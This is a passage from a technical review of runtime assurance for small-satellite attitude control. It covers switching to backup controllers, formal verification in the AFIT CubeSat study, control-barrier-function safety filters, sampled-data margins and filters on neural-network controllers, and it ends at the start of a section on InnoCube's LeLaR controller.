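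They tested the method at the Georgia Institute of Technology on a vehicle that floats on an air bearing and turns by firing 12 cold-gas thrusters. A person with a joystick acted as the primary controller and tried to steer the vehicle's laser beam into a ring about 18 feet away. The mechanism had to keep the beam at least 5 degrees from the forbidden direction. Ten times a second, the computer simulated 0.6 seconds of the joystick command followed by 15 seconds of recovery. It calculated 156 boxes in about a millisecond, a hundredth of the time available. The beam never entered the ring in the minute of motion reported. When the backup took over at 22.5 seconds, it could bring the vehicle into the backup set within 11 seconds, according to the simulation.

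The gain over a stored boundary was large. According to the published figures, the backup set covers a vehicle at rest only up to roughly 80 degrees from the backup's target attitude. The limit was 175 degrees, and the joystick pilot could use most of the range between those two angles.

The guarantee has a small gap because the simulated recovery begins after 0.6 seconds of the joystick command, while the backup may take over at the next control step, after only 0.1 seconds. Starting early normally leaves more room, but the boxes do not strictly cover that path. The test conditions were also easier than a CubeSat's, since motion-capture cameras helped measure the vehicle's attitude and its thrusters, unlike reaction wheels, cannot saturate. A CubeSat version would have to add the wheel speeds to the simulated state.

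### Choosing a backup

A backup should need less information than the primary controller and should leave the satellite somewhere it can remain. These aims often conflict.

A conservative attitude controller, such as a slow PID controller, can finish the manoeuvre that the primary controller began, so the mission loses little. But it needs a full attitude estimate and a sensible target. If the estimator has failed or an operator has uploaded a bad target, the backup makes the same error as the primary controller, only more slowly. Even with a good target, the shortest path may sweep the camera across the Sun.

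A backup controller that only stops the satellite's rotation can be much simpler. It applies a torque of −dω, where ω is the measured angular velocity and d is a positive gain. This reduces the rotational energy at any attitude, and the only sensors it needs are gyroscopes. Hobbs and colleagues list coming to rest as a standard safe state for cars and hovering aircraft, but a satellite at rest is safe only temporarily. If it stops with its solar panel edge-on to the Sun and consumes 15 W, a 40 W h battery lasts less than three hours. Any uncorrected gyroscope bias also leaves the satellite turning slowly.

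Pointing the panels at the Sun removes the power problem, and the satellite can hold that attitude for as long as its wheels have capacity. If the camera is mounted at right angles to the panels, this attitude also keeps the camera 90 degrees from the Sun. But the controller needs the Sun's direction, which sun sensors cannot measure in eclipse. It may also have to turn the satellite up to 180 degrees, which would take about half a minute at full torque for the satellite in the stopping example.

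For most small satellites, it seems best to stop rotating first, then turn slowly towards the Sun once the sensors can find it. Gross suggests something similar, with several recovery controllers and perhaps another used only to manage switching between them. Each added controller creates another handover to verify. The simplest fallback is to switch the actuators off, which suits a satellite that is not yet rotating dangerously.

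### The AFIT study

Kerianne Gross (now Hobbs) and others, working around the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) between 2015 and 2017, produced the most detailed account of a switching design for a CubeSat. *Evaluation of Formal Methods Tools Applied to a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (Gross, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) tested proof tools on a wheel controller. *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (Gross, Clark and colleagues, 2016) added the switch and a backup. Gross gives the full design and results. A journal article, *Run-Time Assurance and Formal Methods Analysis Nonlinear System Applied to Nonlinear System* (Hoffman, Clark and colleagues, 2017), presents the two techniques as complementary, with formal methods finding faults during design and runtime assurance handling those that remain.

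The study uses a computer model of AFIT's 6U satellite and its four tilted wheels. The model is a rigid body with perfect sensors, no outside torques and no faults.

Gross wrote thirteen hypothetical requirements. Most have a threshold, which the satellite must meet, and a stricter objective. The last column of the table gives results for the PID controller that served as the backup.

| | Requirement | Threshold / objective | Result |
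|---|---|---|---|
| R01 | Commanded wheel acceleration | At most 181.3 rad/s² | Proved |
| R02 | Wheel speed | At most 576 rad/s | Proved |
| R03 | Pointing error after settling | 1° / 0.1° | Met in all 257 simulations |
| R04–R06 | Turn to any angle about z, y and x | 0 to 360° | Met in all 1,080 simulations |
| R07 | Peak turning rate | Above 3 / 7 degrees/s | Missed in 2 / 6 of 257 |
| R08 | Drift rate after settling | Below 3 / 1 degrees/min | Met in all 257 |
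| R09 | Total drift after settling | 0.5° / 0.1° | Met in all 257 |
| R10 | Time to settle within 5% | 5 / 2 minutes | Met in all 257 |
| R11 | Time to settle within 2% | 7 / 3 minutes | Met in all 257 |
| R12 | Rise time | 5 / 2 minutes | Met in all 257 |
| R13 | Overshoot | 50% / 25% | Missed in all 257 |

To make a requirement precise enough for a proof tool, Gross split it into a scope, which states when it applies, and a predicate, which states what must then be true. For wheel i with speed ψᵢ, commanded acceleration αᵢ and time step Δt, the first two requirements become

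R01: always, |αᵢ| ≤ 181.3 rad/s²

R02: always, |ψᵢ + αᵢΔt| ≤ 576 rad/s

The turning-rate requirement has a different form:

R07: at some time before settling, |ω| ≥ 3 degrees/s

R01 and R02 must hold at every moment, but R07 only has to hold once. Writing requirements this way also exposes weak ones, such as the objective for drift rate (R08). It is almost true by definition, because the satellite counts as settled only when, among other things, it turns at less than 1 degree per minute.

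### Its decision module and backup

AFIT's decision module receives the state and two sets of four wheel accelerations, one from each controller. It asks the following questions in order:

1. Has the primary controller ever broken a limit before?
2. Does any of its four commands exceed the acceleration limit?
3. Would any command take a wheel over the speed limit by the next step?

If no limit is broken, the module sends the primary controller's commands to the wheels. If any limit is broken, it sends the backup's commands instead and sets a flag that it never clears. Gross reasons that a controller that has broken a limit should not be trusted until someone has reset or redesigned it, and leaves the reset logic to later work. The permanent flag prevents rapid switching between the two controllers, but one corrupted command could disable the primary controller for the rest of the mission.

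The backup is the PID controller with a limiter on its output. The limiter caps each wheel's acceleration at the maximum. If a command would still take a wheel past its top speed, the limiter replaces it with zero, so the wheel keeps its current speed. This protects the motor but can change the direction of the total torque, because the other wheels keep accelerating.

### What the proof tools could do

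The proof starts by assuming that a wheel is within its speed limit. The limiter either passes a command that keeps it there or sends zero, which leaves the speed unchanged. So the wheel is still within its limit at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later one. The decision module sends either a primary command that it has just checked or a backup command covered by this argument, so the proof holds for any primary controller. With two limits on each of four wheels, there are eight properties to prove.

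Gross repeated the proof at three stages of design. The first proof used SpeAR, a tool for writing requirements in a formal language, then under development at Rockwell Collins and the Air Force Research Laboratory. SpeAR took the list of limits and the rules that each component must follow and passed them to a model checker, a program that tries to find a sequence of inputs that would break a property or to prove that none exists. The model checker proved all eight properties in under a second for the backup, for the decision module and for the two combined with an arbitrary primary controller. As expected, it could not prove them for the primary controller alone, because nothing restricted that controller's output.

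The second stage used AGREE, which checks a system's architecture through contracts. Each component guarantees something about its output if its inputs meet stated assumptions. The backup's proved guarantee became an assumption of the decision module, so AGREE never had to analyse everything at once. It reached the same results in about 16 seconds.

For the third stage, Gross modeled the components in Simulink, a simulation program, and checked them with its add-on Simulink Design Verifier. At first the tool gave inconsistent answers for four wheels with identical limiters, which its developers traced to a bug. When Gross tested one property at a time, the acceleration limits passed, but the speed limits failed because a wheel could already be spinning too fast before the controller acted. Gross then added the assumption that every wheel starts within its limit. The tool proved all eight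 properties for the decision module in 23 seconds and gave similar results for the backup. It could not decide whether the properties held for the whole assembly because the mathematics was nonlinear.

Nonlinear mathematics also limited the study to proving two of the thirteen requirements. Those two, R01 and R02, involve comparisons, addition and multiplication by a constant. The other eleven depend on how the satellite turns, and the equations for that multiply variables together, as in q₄ω₁ or ω₂ω₃. None of the three tools could handle such products at the time. In SpeAR and AGREE, Gross avoided them by describing only the limiter, without the PID law or the satellite's motion. Gross and colleagues had already concluded in 2015 that the method was feasible but that the tools needed more work on nonlinear systems.

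### What simulation added

Gross used calculation and simulation for the remaining requirements. The feasibility analysis gave maximum turning rates of 62.2 degrees per second about the x-axis, 30.6 about the y-axis and 68.7 about the z-axis, so the required rate was possible about every axis. The x and y figures use only two of the four wheels, and running the other two in reverse would double both rates.

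The 257 simulated manoeuvres, chosen by space-filling design, came next. In two of them the satellite never reached 3 degrees per second, and in six it never reached 7. All of these were turns of less than 25 degrees, and in one the starting and final attitudes were the same. The requirement is at fault, because a satellite does not need to reach these speeds to turn by a few degrees.

The overshoot results matter more for a backup. All 257 runs broke R13 as first written, largely because the program counted the first small bump in the pointing error as the overshoot. When overshoot was measured as the furthest swing past the target, it still exceeded 25% of the turn in 126 runs and 50% in 76. Some of those turns were small, so a large percentage could mean only a few degrees. Gross recommends stating the limit in degrees instead.

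In another batch of simulations, the satellite turned from zero to every whole degree about each axis separately. Gross calls this a reachability analysis, although it only samples the possible turns and proves nothing about those in between. All 1,080 runs ended within 0.001 degrees of the target, but the satellite first overshot by up to 27.9 degrees about the x-axis, 9.9 about y and 5.1 about z. If this controller were the backup on a satellite whose camera must avoid the Sun, its target attitude would have to be at least 28 degrees from the limit, even with perfect sensors.

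Without the limiter, the PID controller broke the acceleration limit in 63 of the 257 runs but never broke the speed limit.

Only one reported simulation tested the switch to the backup controller. Gross replaced the primary controller with a command that steadily accelerated all four wheels. After 31 seconds the wheels reached their top speed and the decision module switched to the backup, which braked them as hard as it could and completed the intended turn. By then the satellite was spinning at 1.2 radians per second, or nearly 70 degrees per second. The module had allowed this because neither of its limits applies to the satellite's rotation.

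The backup could recover because the model contains no outside torques. All the momentum in the wheels had come from spinning up the body, so slowing the wheels stopped the body's rotation. In orbit, wheels also store momentum from outside torques, and a backup that takes over when the wheels are already at their maximum speed may not be able to stop the satellite's rotation.

### What the proof says about a real satellite

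The proof guarantees that, in the model, no primary controller can send a wheel a command that breaks its acceleration or speed limit, as long as the wheel starts within that limit. Gross and colleagues accurately call the proved properties actuator limitations. A controller that gently turned the camera into the Sun, or held the solar panel edge-on to the Sun until the battery was empty, would never trigger the switch. The switch isn't necessary for enforcing the acceleration and speed limits, since the backup's limiter would work equally well on the primary controller's output. However, the switch also removes a controller known to be faulty.

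Even the wheel limits only partly carry over to hardware. The proof assumes that a wheel's next speed is exactly ψᵢ + αᵢΔt, with no delay in measuring or responding. Gross warns that delays in a real system could break the speed limit and suggests more cautious switching. The limit is also doubtful because it comes from the fastest of three wheels that Gross measured in the laboratory. The other two reached only 549 and 534 rad/s, so the decision module would calculate that they had speed in reserve even at their maximum. The proofs also cover only models of the software. Gross left verifying the code that would run on the satellite for later work.

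To protect the satellite's attitude as well as its motors, the decision module would have to test something like the stopping boundary derived earlier. That boundary contains ω², and the tools of 2016 could not handle products of variables. A designer could replace the curve with a table of safe angles for each range of rates, so that the test needed only comparisons. Proving that the backup stops the satellite within those angles would still require the nonlinear equations of rotation.

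## Correcting unsafe commands by optimisation

A safety filter leaves the primary controller in charge and changes its command only as far as the safety limits require. If a neural network commands a turn that would bring the camera too close to the Sun, the filter may reduce the torque about one axis and pass on the rest of the command unchanged. To do this, it must convert each limit on the satellite's state into a limit on the command it is about to send.

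### From a limit to a condition on the command

Engineers write each limit as a function h(x) that is zero or positive while the satellite respects the limit. For the turning rate ω about one axis, with a maximum of ω_max, a suitable function is

h = ω_max² − ω²

Squaring lets one function cover both directions of rotation.

The filter cannot set h directly, because h depends on the state and the state takes time to change. It can influence how fast h changes. The satellite's equations of motion have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is what the satellite does on its own and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. By the chain rule,

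dh/dt = ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u

A theorem that Nagumo published in 1942 gives the basic requirement: the satellite stays in the set if h is not decreasing wherever h = 0. A filter that acted only at h = 0 would act too late, so designers impose a milder condition everywhere in the set:

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

This is the barrier condition, and γ is its gain, in units of one per second. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the limit, where h is large, but only slowly near the limit and not at all at the limit. If the condition holds at every instant, h never drops below h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. A high gain lets the satellite approach the limit quickly and brake late, while a low gain makes the filter intervene early. The function h is a control barrier function if, from every state in the set, the actuators can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition.

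### The nearest permitted command

At every control step, the filter solves the following problem:

u_act = the command u that minimises |u − u_des|²

subject to dh_i/dt + γ_i h_i ≥ 0 for every limit i, with u within the actuators' range.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear conditions. The conditions can be highly nonlinear in the state, but they are linear in the command, which is the only unknown because the software already has an estimate of the state when it solves the problem.

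Suppose the primary controller requests accelerations of 0.4 and 0.3 degrees per second squared about two axes. If the only active condition caps the first at 0.1, the filter sends (0.1, 0.3), which leaves the second unchanged. If the condition instead limits their sum to 0.1, the nearest permitted command is (0.1, 0.0). A switching design would discard the whole command in both cases.

Which safe command is nearest to the original depends on how the designer expresses the command. In McQuinn and colleagues' active set invariance filter for a 6U CubeSat, the command consists of the accelerations of three wheels, one along each body axis. The satellite's inertia about the z-axis is about two and a half times its inertia about the x-axis. The same correction to a wheel's acceleration therefore changes the rotation about x roughly two and a half times as much as the rotation about z, but the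 filter treats both corrections as equally large.

### Limits that torque reaches only indirectly

A torque directly changes the turning rate, so the barrier condition for a rate limit contains the commanded torque. For a limit on the angle between a camera and the Sun, dh/dt contains the turning rate but no torque, so the filter cannot enforce the condition by adjusting the command. Such a limit has relative degree two, meaning that h must be differentiated twice before the torque appears.

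A higher-order barrier condition deals with this by stacking one condition on another. It first defines

Ψ = dh/dt + γ₁h

and then applies the barrier condition to Ψ:

dΨ/dt + γ₂Ψ ≥ 0

If Ψ starts out non-negative, it stays that way, and then so does h. For a turn about one axis, let h be the angle left before the limit, ω the speed of approach and a the acceleration towards the limit. The condition becomes

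a ≤ γ₁γ₂h − (γ₁ + γ₂)ω

With 10 degrees left and both gains at 0.1 per second, a satellite approaching at 0.3 degrees per second may still accelerate at up to 0.04 degrees per second squared. If it is approaching at 1 degree per second, it must brake at 0.1 degrees per second squared or more.

Requiring Ψ to be non-negative also caps the speed of approach at γ₁h. With these gains, a satellite moving at 1 degree per second must start slowing down 10 degrees from the limit. This is very cautious, because a satellite that can brake at 2 degrees per second squared could stop from that speed within a quarter of a degree. Raising γ₁ to 2 would allow full speed until half a degree remained, but would use all of the available braking.

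Temperature and battery charge are one step further removed from the torque command. Torque changes the turning rate, the rate changes the angle to the Sun, the angle changes the flow of heat or power, and that flow changes the temperature or charge. The response is slow. By McQuinn and colleagues' figures, an aluminium face at 8.5 °C in direct sunlight takes about ten minutes to reach the 10 °C limit, ignoring heat from the Earth.

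The battery limit poses another problem. When the solar panel points more than 90 degrees away from the Sun, it produces no power, and a small turn in any direction makes no difference. The derivatives with respect to torque are then zero, so the filter has no indication of which way to turn. McQuinn and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the panel's angle from the Sun, θ_P:

h = E − E_min − kθ_P

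where E is the stored energy. The further the panel points from the Sun, the more charge the battery must hold, and the filter can improve h by turning the panel back. The temperature limit includes similar terms for the angles of the Sun and the Earth. These terms make the limits stricter than the operators' original requirements, by an amount that depends on how the designer tunes k.

### Operators' concerns as constraints

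McQuinn and colleagues designed their filter for a CubeSat that inspects another spacecraft. They took its limits from safety requirements that Hobbs and two co-authors had formalised in 2021, based on satellite operators' concerns.

| Concern | Function that must stay at or above zero | Value in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight can blind a sensor | θ_S − φ/2 − β, where θ_S is the angle between sensor and Sun | Field of view φ = 60° and buffer β = 10°, so at least 40° from the Sun |
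| The antenna must reach the ground station | φ_A/2 − θ_G, where θ_G is the angle between antenna and station | Field of view φ_A = 180°, so within 90° of the Earth's direction |
| Components can overheat | T_max − T, with added angle terms | 10 °C on one face |
| The battery can run down | E − E_min, with an added angle term | 1 kJ |
| Fast rotation can damage the structure and delay new manoeuvres | ω_max² − ω² for each axis | 1 degree per second |
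| Wheels have a top speed | ψ_max² − ψ² for each wheel | 576 rad/s |

A cap of 2 degrees per second squared on the body's acceleration needed different treatment, because acceleration is not part of the state. The study enforces it by narrowing the range of permitted wheel accelerations. For the first wheel, of inertia D, the bound is

|dψ₁/dt| ≤ (J₁ a_max − |J₂ − J₃| ω_max²) / D

where a_max is the cap. The subtracted term reserves room for the coupling between the axes. With the study's figures, the three wheels may accelerate at no more than 19, 37 and 48 rad/s², although the motors could reach 181.3.

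Some of these limits can conflict. With the Sun overhead, pointing the antenna straight down cuts off the solar panel's power and exposes the opposite face, whose temperature the study tracks, to direct sunlight. The wide 180-degree field of view allows a compromise, but a narrow antenna beam might not.

### Ranking limits that conflict

If no command satisfies all the conditions, the quadratic program has no solution. Designers can avoid this by attaching a slack variable δ to a limit they are willing to break:

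minimise |u − u_des|² + pδ²

subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ δ for that limit.

A negative δ relaxes the condition. The penalty p is very large, for example 10¹², so the filter uses the slack only when necessary. At least one limit must have no slack.

Suppose the Sun limit requires an acceleration of −0.5 degrees per second squared or less, while the antenna limit requires at least +0.2. With slack only on the antenna limit, the filter sends −0.5, which misses the antenna condition by 0.7. If both limits had slack, with the Sun penalty 100 times the antenna penalty, the filter would send about −0.493 and break both conditions, though the Sun condition only slightly. A designer who wants strict priority should therefore give the most important limit no slack.

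In early tests, McQuinn and colleagues' satellite broke its communication limit more often than any other. They put the slack on that limit, reasoning that a satellite needs its ground link only during passes. To show that the choice matters, they ran the satellite twice from the same starting state. With slack on the communication limit, the satellite broke that limit after about 1,100 seconds and respected the others. With slack on the Sun limit, the sensor entered the exclusion zone at about 1,800 seconds. According to the text, the communication limit held in the second run, but the plot's caption lists violations of the communication and battery limits too, which makes the demonstration less clear.

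### What the simulations found

McQuinn and colleagues first tested the filter with an active primary controller, a deliberately aggressive proportional-derivative law. It drove the satellite towards one attitude for 1,000 seconds and towards another for the next 1,000. Without the filter, the satellite exceeded its rate and acceleration limits within seconds of a new command, and the battery fell below its minimum after about 400 seconds. With the filter, the satellite violated only the communication limit, and only slightly.

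They then ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each, about a third of an orbit, with a control step of one second. Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads test values evenly over each variable's range, supplied the starting states. A 5% buffer kept the starts away from the limits, and the program redrew any start that failed a barrier condition. In 98.32% of the runs the satellite broke none of the limits counted. The published percentages imply 84 failures:

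| Limit broken | Runs |
|---|---|
| Sun exclusion | 43 |
| Speed of the y wheel | 40 |
| Speed of the z wheel | 34 |
| Battery charge | 32 |
| Speed of the x wheel | 4 |
| Temperature | 2 |

The satellite broke one limit in 35 of these runs, two in 29, three in 18 and four in 2. These figures account for every violation in the table, so no run broke the limit on the body's turning rate.

Failures were more common when the y or z wheel started near its top speed, which may have left the filter without enough torque to turn the sensor away from the Sun. Every run began in a state that satisfied all the barrier conditions, so none would have failed if the set of such states had been forward invariant. Barrier functions that are each valid alone can together leave no permitted command.

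In a companion study, *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) found the same problem among several spacecraft. They simulated five satellites moving around a sixth. One central filter for all five kept every limit in 2,000 runs, while separate filters did so in only 90.95% of runs. All the failures involved a Sun limit whose formula assumed that each satellite could brake at full thrust, but other limits sometimes needed that thrust. Without the Sun limit, the separate filters also succeeded in every run.

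The 98.32% comes from an easy test. No primary controller was active in the 5,000 runs, so nothing was pushing the satellite towards its limits. The simulation had exact measurements, no disturbances and no eclipses, and breaking the communication limit did not count as a failure. At the satellite's constant 15 W, a 35-minute eclipse would take 31.5 kJ from the battery, while the two starting charges given in the study's examples are 7.3 and 3.4 kJ. One run presented as a success also starts at 1.16 degrees per second about the x-axis, above the stated limit of 1, which casts some doubt on how the simulation applied that limit.

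The most serious weakness is that the program passes on the original command when the solver fails. In the 5,000 runs that command was zero, so the satellite coasted. With a faulty primary controller, it would be the command the filter was meant to stop. A flight design should hand over to a backup controller instead.

### Between control steps

The barrier condition guarantees safety only if it holds at every instant. Flight software checks it at intervals and holds the command constant in between, so the condition can fail between checks even if they are only one second apart.

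Consider one axis with a limit of 1 degree per second, a gain of 1 per second and a control step of one second. Since h = 1 − ω², the barrier condition is −2ωa + 1 − ω² ≥ 0. For a positive turning rate, this gives

a ≤ (1 − ω²) / 2ω

At 0.9 degrees per second, the filter permits an acceleration of 0.19/1.8, or about 0.106 degrees per second squared. A filter that updated continuously would reduce this acceleration as the satellite sped up, and the rate after one second would be 0.964 degrees per second. If the acceleration is held constant for the whole second, the rate reaches 1.006 degrees per second, just over the limit.

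At 0.1 degrees per second the result is much worse. The formula permits accelerations of up to 4.95 degrees per second squared, so a request for 2 degrees per second squared passes through unchanged. After one second at that acceleration, the satellite is turning at 2.1 degrees per second, more than twice the limit. At rest, the condition does not restrict the acceleration at all, because the square of the rate is momentarily constant whatever the acceleration.

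Lowering the gain helps at 0.9 degrees per second but not near rest. In this simple case, replacing the squared limit with the pair 1 − ω and 1 + ω solves the problem, because it gives a ≤ 1 − ω for positive accelerations. The filter then permits accelerations of up to 0.1 at 0.9 degrees per second and up to 0.9 at 0.1, and in both cases the largest permitted acceleration brings the satellite exactly to its limit at the end of the step. McQuinn and colleagues used the squared form and a one-second step but also tuned biases that add a buffer, so the example shows a hazard of the method and does not reproduce their filter. Their 5,000 runs were very unlikely to expose this hazard, since no primary controller was requesting large accelerations.

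A general remedy is to enforce a stricter condition at each sample than the continuous one. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) compare three ways to set the margin. The crudest multiplies the condition's fastest possible rate of change by the length of the step. A finer method uses the largest change among the states that the satellite could reach before the next sample. Both ensure that the continuous condition holds throughout the step.

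Their third method bounds how sharply h can curve downwards. If η is the largest possible value of −d²h/dt² and T is the length of the step, then at any time τ within the step

h(t + τ) ≥ h(t) + τ dh/dt − ½ητ²

The right-hand side stays non-negative for the whole step if, at the sample,

dh/dt + h/T ≥ ½ηT

The third method gives up much less of the safe set than the second. Breeden and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that had to keep an instrument at least 36 degrees from an object such as the Sun, using steps of 0.1 seconds. By their figures, the second method, even with its best achievable margin, would keep a stationary instrument about 90 degrees from the object, while the third would let it come within about 37 degrees. Shortening the step to 0.01 seconds makes the third method's margin 100 times smaller, but the second's only 10 times smaller.

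In the one-axis example, an acceleration of at most 2 degrees per second squared gives η = 8. With one-second steps, h would have to be at least 4 before the satellite could accelerate in the direction it was already turning. Since h never exceeds 1, the method is unusable with steps that long. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the minimum h falls to 0.04, which lowers the effective limit from 1 degree per second to about 0.98. For many designs, running the filter more often will help more than tuning it.

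### A sampled filter for attitude

Pointing limits need more work, because applying the third method directly can require unlimited torque near the boundary. In 2023 Breeden and Panagou, in *Autonomous Spacecraft Attitude Reorientation Using Robust Sampled-Data Control Barrier Functions*, solved this for a simulated 6U CubeSat with four wheels and a control step of 0.2 seconds. They write safe states as h ≤ 0. With the sign reversed to match the formulas above, the function for a satellite turning towards the Sun is

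h = c − (dc/dt)² / 2μ

where c is the cosine of the smallest permitted angle minus the cosine of the present one. This has the same form as the stopping rule for a switching boundary, ω²/2a, with μ as the deceleration that the filter can count on. At each step, the software calculates the worst values that c and h could have at the next sample, allowing for disturbances up to a stated size. It accepts only commands that keep both values above small margins.

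A simple estimate of the overshoot between samples would have removed about 0.16 degrees of pointing freedom. The paper's analysis reduced this loss to 2.3 arcseconds, less than a thousandth of a degree. Sampling and disturbances have a greater effect on μ, which falls from 0.0025 to 0.00167. The filter's calculations can therefore use only two thirds of the braking that continuous control would allow.

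Breeden and Panagou limit the satellite's turning rate by limiting its rotational energy. A direct limit on the rate would need a margin of about 10%, while the energy limit needs 3.3%. The margin falls to 0.8% when the calculation uses the actual command, which the software knows, instead of the worst possible one.

In Breeden and Panagou's first simulation, two instruments had to stay 45 degrees from the Sun during a turn. The filtered controller came within 0.1 degrees of its target in 207 seconds. Three controllers from earlier work took between 339 and 1,720 seconds, and one of them briefly broke a pointing limit. Breeden and Panagou acknowledge that careful tuning can make the other methods behave similarly, though without the proof.

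The filter's main practical weakness appeared when the exclusion zone was widened to 54 degrees. The satellite turned to the edge of the zone and stayed there, safe but unable to reach its target, because a filter finds the best command for the present step and does not plan a route around an obstacle. With the same filter applied to a controller that could steer around the zone, the satellite reached its target in 374 seconds. A slower tuning of that controller took 1,080 seconds without the filter.

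They also tested the design in 42, NASA's open-source attitude simulator, in a circular orbit at 500 km. An instrument had to stay at least 25 degrees from the Sun, and a star tracker at least 45 degrees from the Sun and 30 from the Moon. The satellite stayed within every limit over a sequence of targets, stopping short of three that lay too close to the Sun.

Breeden and Panagou's proof covers one barrier function at a time. They do not prove that several together always leave at least one permitted command, a condition that probably failed in McQuinn and colleagues' runs. They also assume that another system keeps the reaction wheels from saturating. *Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Reaction Wheel Constraints* (2024) points out this omission and proposes barrier functions that include the wheels' limits.

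### Filtering a learned controller

Engineers can also discourage unsafe behaviour while they train a neural-network controller. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) notes that safety claims for such controllers depend on whether the designer penalises violations, caps their expected number or enforces safety limits with a runtime filter. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) measured the difference between penalising violations and using a runtime filter.

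Researchers trained a network by trial and error to turn a simulated satellite without pointing its telescope into a single forbidden cone. Training began without the cone. The researchers then placed cones across the network's usual path and subtracted points whenever the telescope came near one. The network learned to steer around the cone, but it still broke the limit in 2.66% of 10,000 test runs with turns of 80 to 180 degrees.

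| | Network alone | With filter, μ = 0.0025 | With filter, μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the limit | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never settled | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Mean settling time | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |

Adding Breeden and Panagou's filter to the same network eliminated the violations and lengthened the average manoeuvre by less than a second. There were no failures in 10,000 runs, so the true failure rate for such cases is probably below 0.03%. The filter left pointing accuracy unchanged and slightly reduced total control effort.

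The last column shows the effect of a poor setting. A very small μ amounts to assuming that the satellite can barely brake, so the filter intervenes much earlier than necessary. Yang and Ben-Larbi took their upper limit for μ, 0.0025, from Breeden and Panagou, who had calculated it for their own CubeSat. The satellite in the 2026 study can accelerate roughly four times as fast about its slowest axis, so a higher value might have been safe.

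The filter did not correct the network's other faults. In the 0.22% of runs that never settled, the satellite came to rest slightly off target or kept circling around the wrong attitude. Yang and Ben-Larbi checked these runs individually and traced the fault to the network. Their simulation included no disturbances, and the simulated satellite had about a thousand times the inertia of a 6U CubeSat.

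*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem of combining limits. It splits the safety filter for a spacecraft with a robot arm into three, for position, attitude and the arm. Each filter solves its own small quadratic program, and later filters treat the corrected commands of earlier ones as known inputs. The attitude filter enforces a pointing cone, a turning-rate limit and the actuators' limits. The team tested the design on captures of tumbling targets in Basilisk, a detailed spacecraft simulator.

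*SafeSpace* (2026) applies an implicit filter to a satellite that cannot produce torque about every axis and must protect itself from the Sun. The satellite could not both stay safe and follow its target with only one backup set to return to, but it could with several backup controllers, each settling at a different attitude.

### Filter or switch

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from docking rather than attitude control. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) simulated a 12 kg spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 km away. It had to stay below a fixed maximum speed and slow down as it came closer. An aggressive primary controller did not account for either limit, and each of the four families of runtime assurance had to correct it.

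| | How it intervened | Computation time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Held the spacecraft at the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit optimisation | Acted gradually and kept it just inside the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | Switched rapidly between the two controllers | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimisation | Looked the same as explicit optimisation | 13.33 |

The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, given as multiples of the fastest. All four designs kept the spacecraft safe. Optimisation more than tripled the computing time when the safe set was explicit, but added only 18% when it was implicit, because simulating the backup took most of the computing time. A spacecraft that can run an implicit switch can probably run an implicit filter too, provided its engineers can supply the extra derivatives. The ratios may differ for attitude control, where the equations of motion are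 nonlinear and a useful simulation has to cover more than the five seconds used here.

Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit methods wherever engineers can define the safe set, and switching where computing power is scarce. They prefer optimisation for operational use if the computer can run it, because it interferes less with the primary controller and handles several limits at once better. This preference seems right for attitude control as long as the solver finds an answer, whereas switching needs no solver.

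The two methods can also work together. Dunlap and colleagues describe a layered design in which a filter makes routine corrections, a latched backup takes over if the filter is insufficient or impaired by a fault, and a Sun-pointing safe mode is the last resort. The 2023 inspection study uses a similar combination to limit fuel use. Every filter correction uses fuel, so a fuel limit inside the filter could prevent it from enforcing the other limits. The study instead uses a latched switch that sends the spacecraft into a parking orbit around its target before the fuel allowance runs out.

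## Hard limits and automatic shutdown on the InnoCube satellite

InnoCube, a 3U CubeSat, has flown a neural-network attitude controller within fixed limits. The flight software caps every command to the reaction wheels. If a measurement still exceeds a limit, the software turns the controller off and lets the satellite drift. This protection is simpler than a safety filter or a switch to a backup controller.

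The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built the 4.2 kg InnoCube satellite, mainly to test a wireless data network and an experimental battery that forms part of the structure. It reached an orbit about 510 km high on 14 January 2025. The neural network belongs to a separate project called LeLaR, a German abbreviation for an in-orbit demonstrator of learning attitude control. According to the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025), the German government has funded LeLaR since July 2024 with about €430,000. The satellite's design was complete by then, so the project had to use the existing hardware. The paper *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller, its limits and the flights.

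### A network trained in simulation

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a simulator, receives a score after each action and adjusts its weights to raise the total. Once per simulated second, the network received 39 numbers, including the attitude error and rotation rate at two successive moments and its last command to the wheels. Two moments are enough to show how the satellite responds to a torque. The software prevented unwinding by reversing the sign of the error quaternion whenever its scalar part was negative.

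The network received up to 11 points for each second the satellite was motionless and within about 1 degree of its target. It received at most 1 point for each second the satellite spent approaching the target, and it lost points when the satellite moved away.

A network trained on only one simulated satellite may fail on a real one that differs slightly. The team therefore varied the simulation from run to run, a technique called domain randomisation. They changed the moments of inertia by up to 15% about each axis, altered the orbit, and added sensor noise 20% stronger than they had measured on a ground copy of InnoCube in a vacuum chamber.

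The original controller had one subnetwork for the wheels and another for the magnetorquers, which were meant to keep the wheels from building up too much momentum. Unloading the wheels would have taken more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), but at first the team could run experiments only while the satellite was in view, for at most about 12 minutes, so they flew only the wheel subnetwork.

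### From failure analysis to a safety cage

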